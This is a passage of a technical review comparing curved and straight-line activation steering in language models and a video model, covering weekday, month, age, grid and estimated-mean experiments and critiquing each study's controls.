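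To steer, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn along a curve or a straight line from one average to another. Along the curve, probability moved through adjacent values in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent values, and near the middle, words that were not possible answers sometimes had more total probability than any single answer.

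Such jumps suggest that distance from the centre also matters, or that the real curve bends in more than two dimensions. A perfect circle would not cause them if later layers used only the angle, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday. However, these two days take up only 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each steered output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve:

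D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

D is 0 when p and q are identical. The table gives the sum of D over the 50 points, along with the results of two other tests. The distance columns give the correlation between distances in activation space, measured in a straight line or along the curve, and distances along the output curve. The last two columns show how closely a path follows the activation curve.

| Answers | Deviation, straight | Deviation, curved | Distances, straight | Distances, curved | Reverse test, straight line (R²) | Reverse test, optimised path (R²) |
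|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The straight path deviates 2.6 to 3.0 times as much as the curved one. For days, the straight path's total deviation is 0.93, or 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of about 98%. For ages, the overlap is about 76% on the straight path and 90% on the curve. By this measure, straight steering does little harm for days on average, though the middle of the path could be much worse than the average.

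Part of the difference may come from how much of the activation each method replaces. Straight steering replaced all of it, including information about the prompt unrelated to the answer. Curved steering replaced only the 64 components in which the activations for the task vary most. For the ages, the curve also contains more information, since it passes through 91 averages while each straight line uses two. A useful control would connect the same averages with short straight segments to test whether the smooth curve adds anything beyond the averages.

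### What the distances and the reverse test add

The correlations of distances are weaker support for curves than they appear, even for ages (0.36 compared with 0.999), because a high value along the curves is almost guaranteed. Both curves pass through the ages in the same order, so if neighbouring points are roughly evenly spaced on each, both distances depend mainly on the number of years between two ages. Under these conditions, even unrelated points joined in a fixed order would give a high correlation.

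Wurgaft and colleagues compare straight distances between activations with distances along the output curve, which also puts the straight distances at a disadvantage. Distances along the curve keep growing with the age gap, while the straight distance between two sets of output probabilities stops growing once they no longer overlap. Comparing straight distances in both spaces would show whether the correlation for ages is poor because activations and outputs don't match or only because of how distance is measured.

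The reverse test is more informative because it starts from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and used no information about the activation curve. For days, months and letters, it still found paths fairly close to that curve, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, but for ages the R² was only 0.47.

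In three of the tasks, the search included a small penalty to keep the length of each activation close to a value interpolated between the endpoints. The penalty could favour a path around a circle over one through its middle, but the search for days had no such penalty and still reached 0.77.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a structure that the model could not have memorised in training. They assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The average activations for the squares formed a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet shifted the predicted position along one grid direction and barely changed it along the other, whereas steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

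The last example is a small video model trained on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. The model turns each frame into 64 numbers and predicts the next frame. A linear probe recovers the car's position from these numbers with an R² of about 0.95. But the positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so frames from opposite ends of the track can have similar representations.

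They steered the car from position −0.4 to 0.4. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the decoded frames. When they steered along the straight line, it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end. As in Rayworld, a linear probe could decode the position well even though its encoding did not follow a straight line. The experiment shows that steering along a line between two averages failed here, but it did not test steering with the probe's own weights.

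In this model, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. But Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "outputs" from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position, rather than using the decoded frames, so both curves come from the same vectors. The decoded frames are better evidence because the rest of the model produces them.

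### Steering an estimated average

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie on a smooth curve.

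The goal of one experiment was to raise the mean of a model's predictions from 300 to 500 without changing their spread. The straight path started from activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predictions spread out much more widely by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along a curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

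Probe weights had the same problem. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a separate weight vector for each of nine means, and it identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But steering along the weights for 700 minus the weights for 300 pushed the predictions away from the intended shape. When they changed the direction gradually from one mean's weights to the next, the spread stayed roughly constant, but only between 300 and 500. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also did worse on pairs of means further along the curve. So high accuracy on the full set of means did not mean that any one direction would work across the range.

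A wide spread can be a natural response to changing evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. The extra spread is still a side effect for someone who wants to change only the mean.

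Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the curve in the activations, but the shape of a normal distribution doesn't require a curve. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the log-probability of a number x is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + constant

where the constant is the same for every x. This is affine in μ. They steered at the last layer, where the score of each number is an affine function of the activation, apart from a final normalisation. Halfway between exact distributions with means of 300 and 700, a straight step would therefore give exactly the intended distribution.

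The probabilities of unlikely numbers may explain the difference. In an exact normal distribution with a mean of 300, the number 700 is only 0.03% as likely as 300. At the midpoint between the exact distributions, 300 is then 14% as likely as 500. If the model makes distant numbers too likely, say 1% as likely as the mean instead of 0.03%, 300 becomes 74% as likely as 500, and the midpoint distribution is almost flat between them. Errors too small to notice in the two original distributions can therefore make the midpoint distribution much wider.

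### Finding a path without labels

Fitting these curves requires a labelled average for every value and knowledge of the order of the values. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both requirements. They trained a network to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for the corresponding prompts. They then steer along the path that changes the code least in total. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but doesn't need prompt labels or the order of the answers.

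They tested it on the same four tasks in an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. Deviation again measures distance from natural outputs, but on a different scale from the earlier table. The last two columns give the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path.

| Answers | Deviation, straight | Deviation, labelled curve | Deviation, learned path | Target probability, straight or labelled curve | Target probability, learned path |
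|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned path stayed closer to natural outputs for days and months but not for letters and ages. It reached the intended age with high probability, but passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the labelled curve. For days, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the path directly from the model's last layers, without the learned code, and got the same results, so the code seems to be a good approximation there.

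These results don't isolate the benefit of a curved path, because the learned path replaced the whole activation, while the straight line and the labelled curve both replaced only 64 components. Testing a straight line through the full activation space could show how much of the improvement comes from replacing more of the activation, but Oozeer and colleagues didn't run that test.

The straight line and the labelled curve had almost the same deviation when both were confined to 64 components. This appears to contradict Wurgaft and colleagues, whose straight line replaced everything, not just 64 components. But neither path steered well in the new test. For days, only 29% of paths ended with the intended answer as the most likely word, and at 95% of the points along the way the most likely word wasn't a day. Two methods that barely change the answer can have similar deviations whether or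 not the representation is curved.

Oozeer and colleagues also tried a version that learns only from distances between activations, with no information about outputs. It didn't steer the model, but they tested it only with 64 components, where versions that used the outputs also failed. The restriction to 64 components may therefore have caused the failure, rather than the missing output information.

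### Seven stops on a circle

A smooth curve drawn through seven weekday averages will have points between Monday and Tuesday even if the model never uses them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses such points. When they moved the activation evenly around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the change was smoother. A smooth change in the activation near the output can therefore produce a smooth change in probabilities even if earlier layers represent the days as separate states.

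The points between days could represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" shifts a day towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next one. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step along a straight direction outside the circle's plane, computed from "late" and "early" phrases, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier when taken towards "early" and 1.1 hours later when taken towards "late". The change was consistent across 12 prompts.

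The activations also stayed near the angle of one of the two days when a sentence was uncertain between them, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. Moving activations in a straight line through the middle of the circle therefore changes the model's representation of how certain the day is.

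In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues removed most of the scatter by subtracting the shift that each context caused in all seven days alike, which left seven separate clusters. This favors simple edits, because if context moves all the days together, the vector from Monday to Thursday should be similar in different texts.

The outputs may cause some of the step-like behaviour, since day names are separate words. When Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the output, a weaker version of the pattern remained. They studied only days, which are discrete, so their result may not extend to ages or estimated means.

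### When the route matters

Most of these experiments interpolate between two known endpoints instead of adding one probe's weight vector to every activation. This makes the straight path look better than ordinary steering would, because it always ends at the target, whereas a probe direction might never pass near it. But the comparison also counts every point along the way, which makes the straight path look worse, even though a user who wants the model to answer "Thursday" needs only the last point.

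If only the endpoint matters, the difference between the two averages is enough, and a separate vector for each pair of values can replace a single global direction. Intermediate values matter when someone wants to adjust a quantity gradually, such as an estimated mean or the position of a car. A series of short straight steps can then approximate the curve, but the direction has to change along the way, as the gradient of a nonlinear probe does.

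These methods also require researchers to know what lies between the endpoints. Ages and months have an agreed order, and the model states the value directly in its answer to each question. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that refusal and sycophancy are harder, because a model expresses them over many words and researchers have no agreed scale for them. Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues tested on behavioural traits, needs no such scale. But without intermediate examples, it is hard to check whether a point halfway along its curve represents half as much of the trait.
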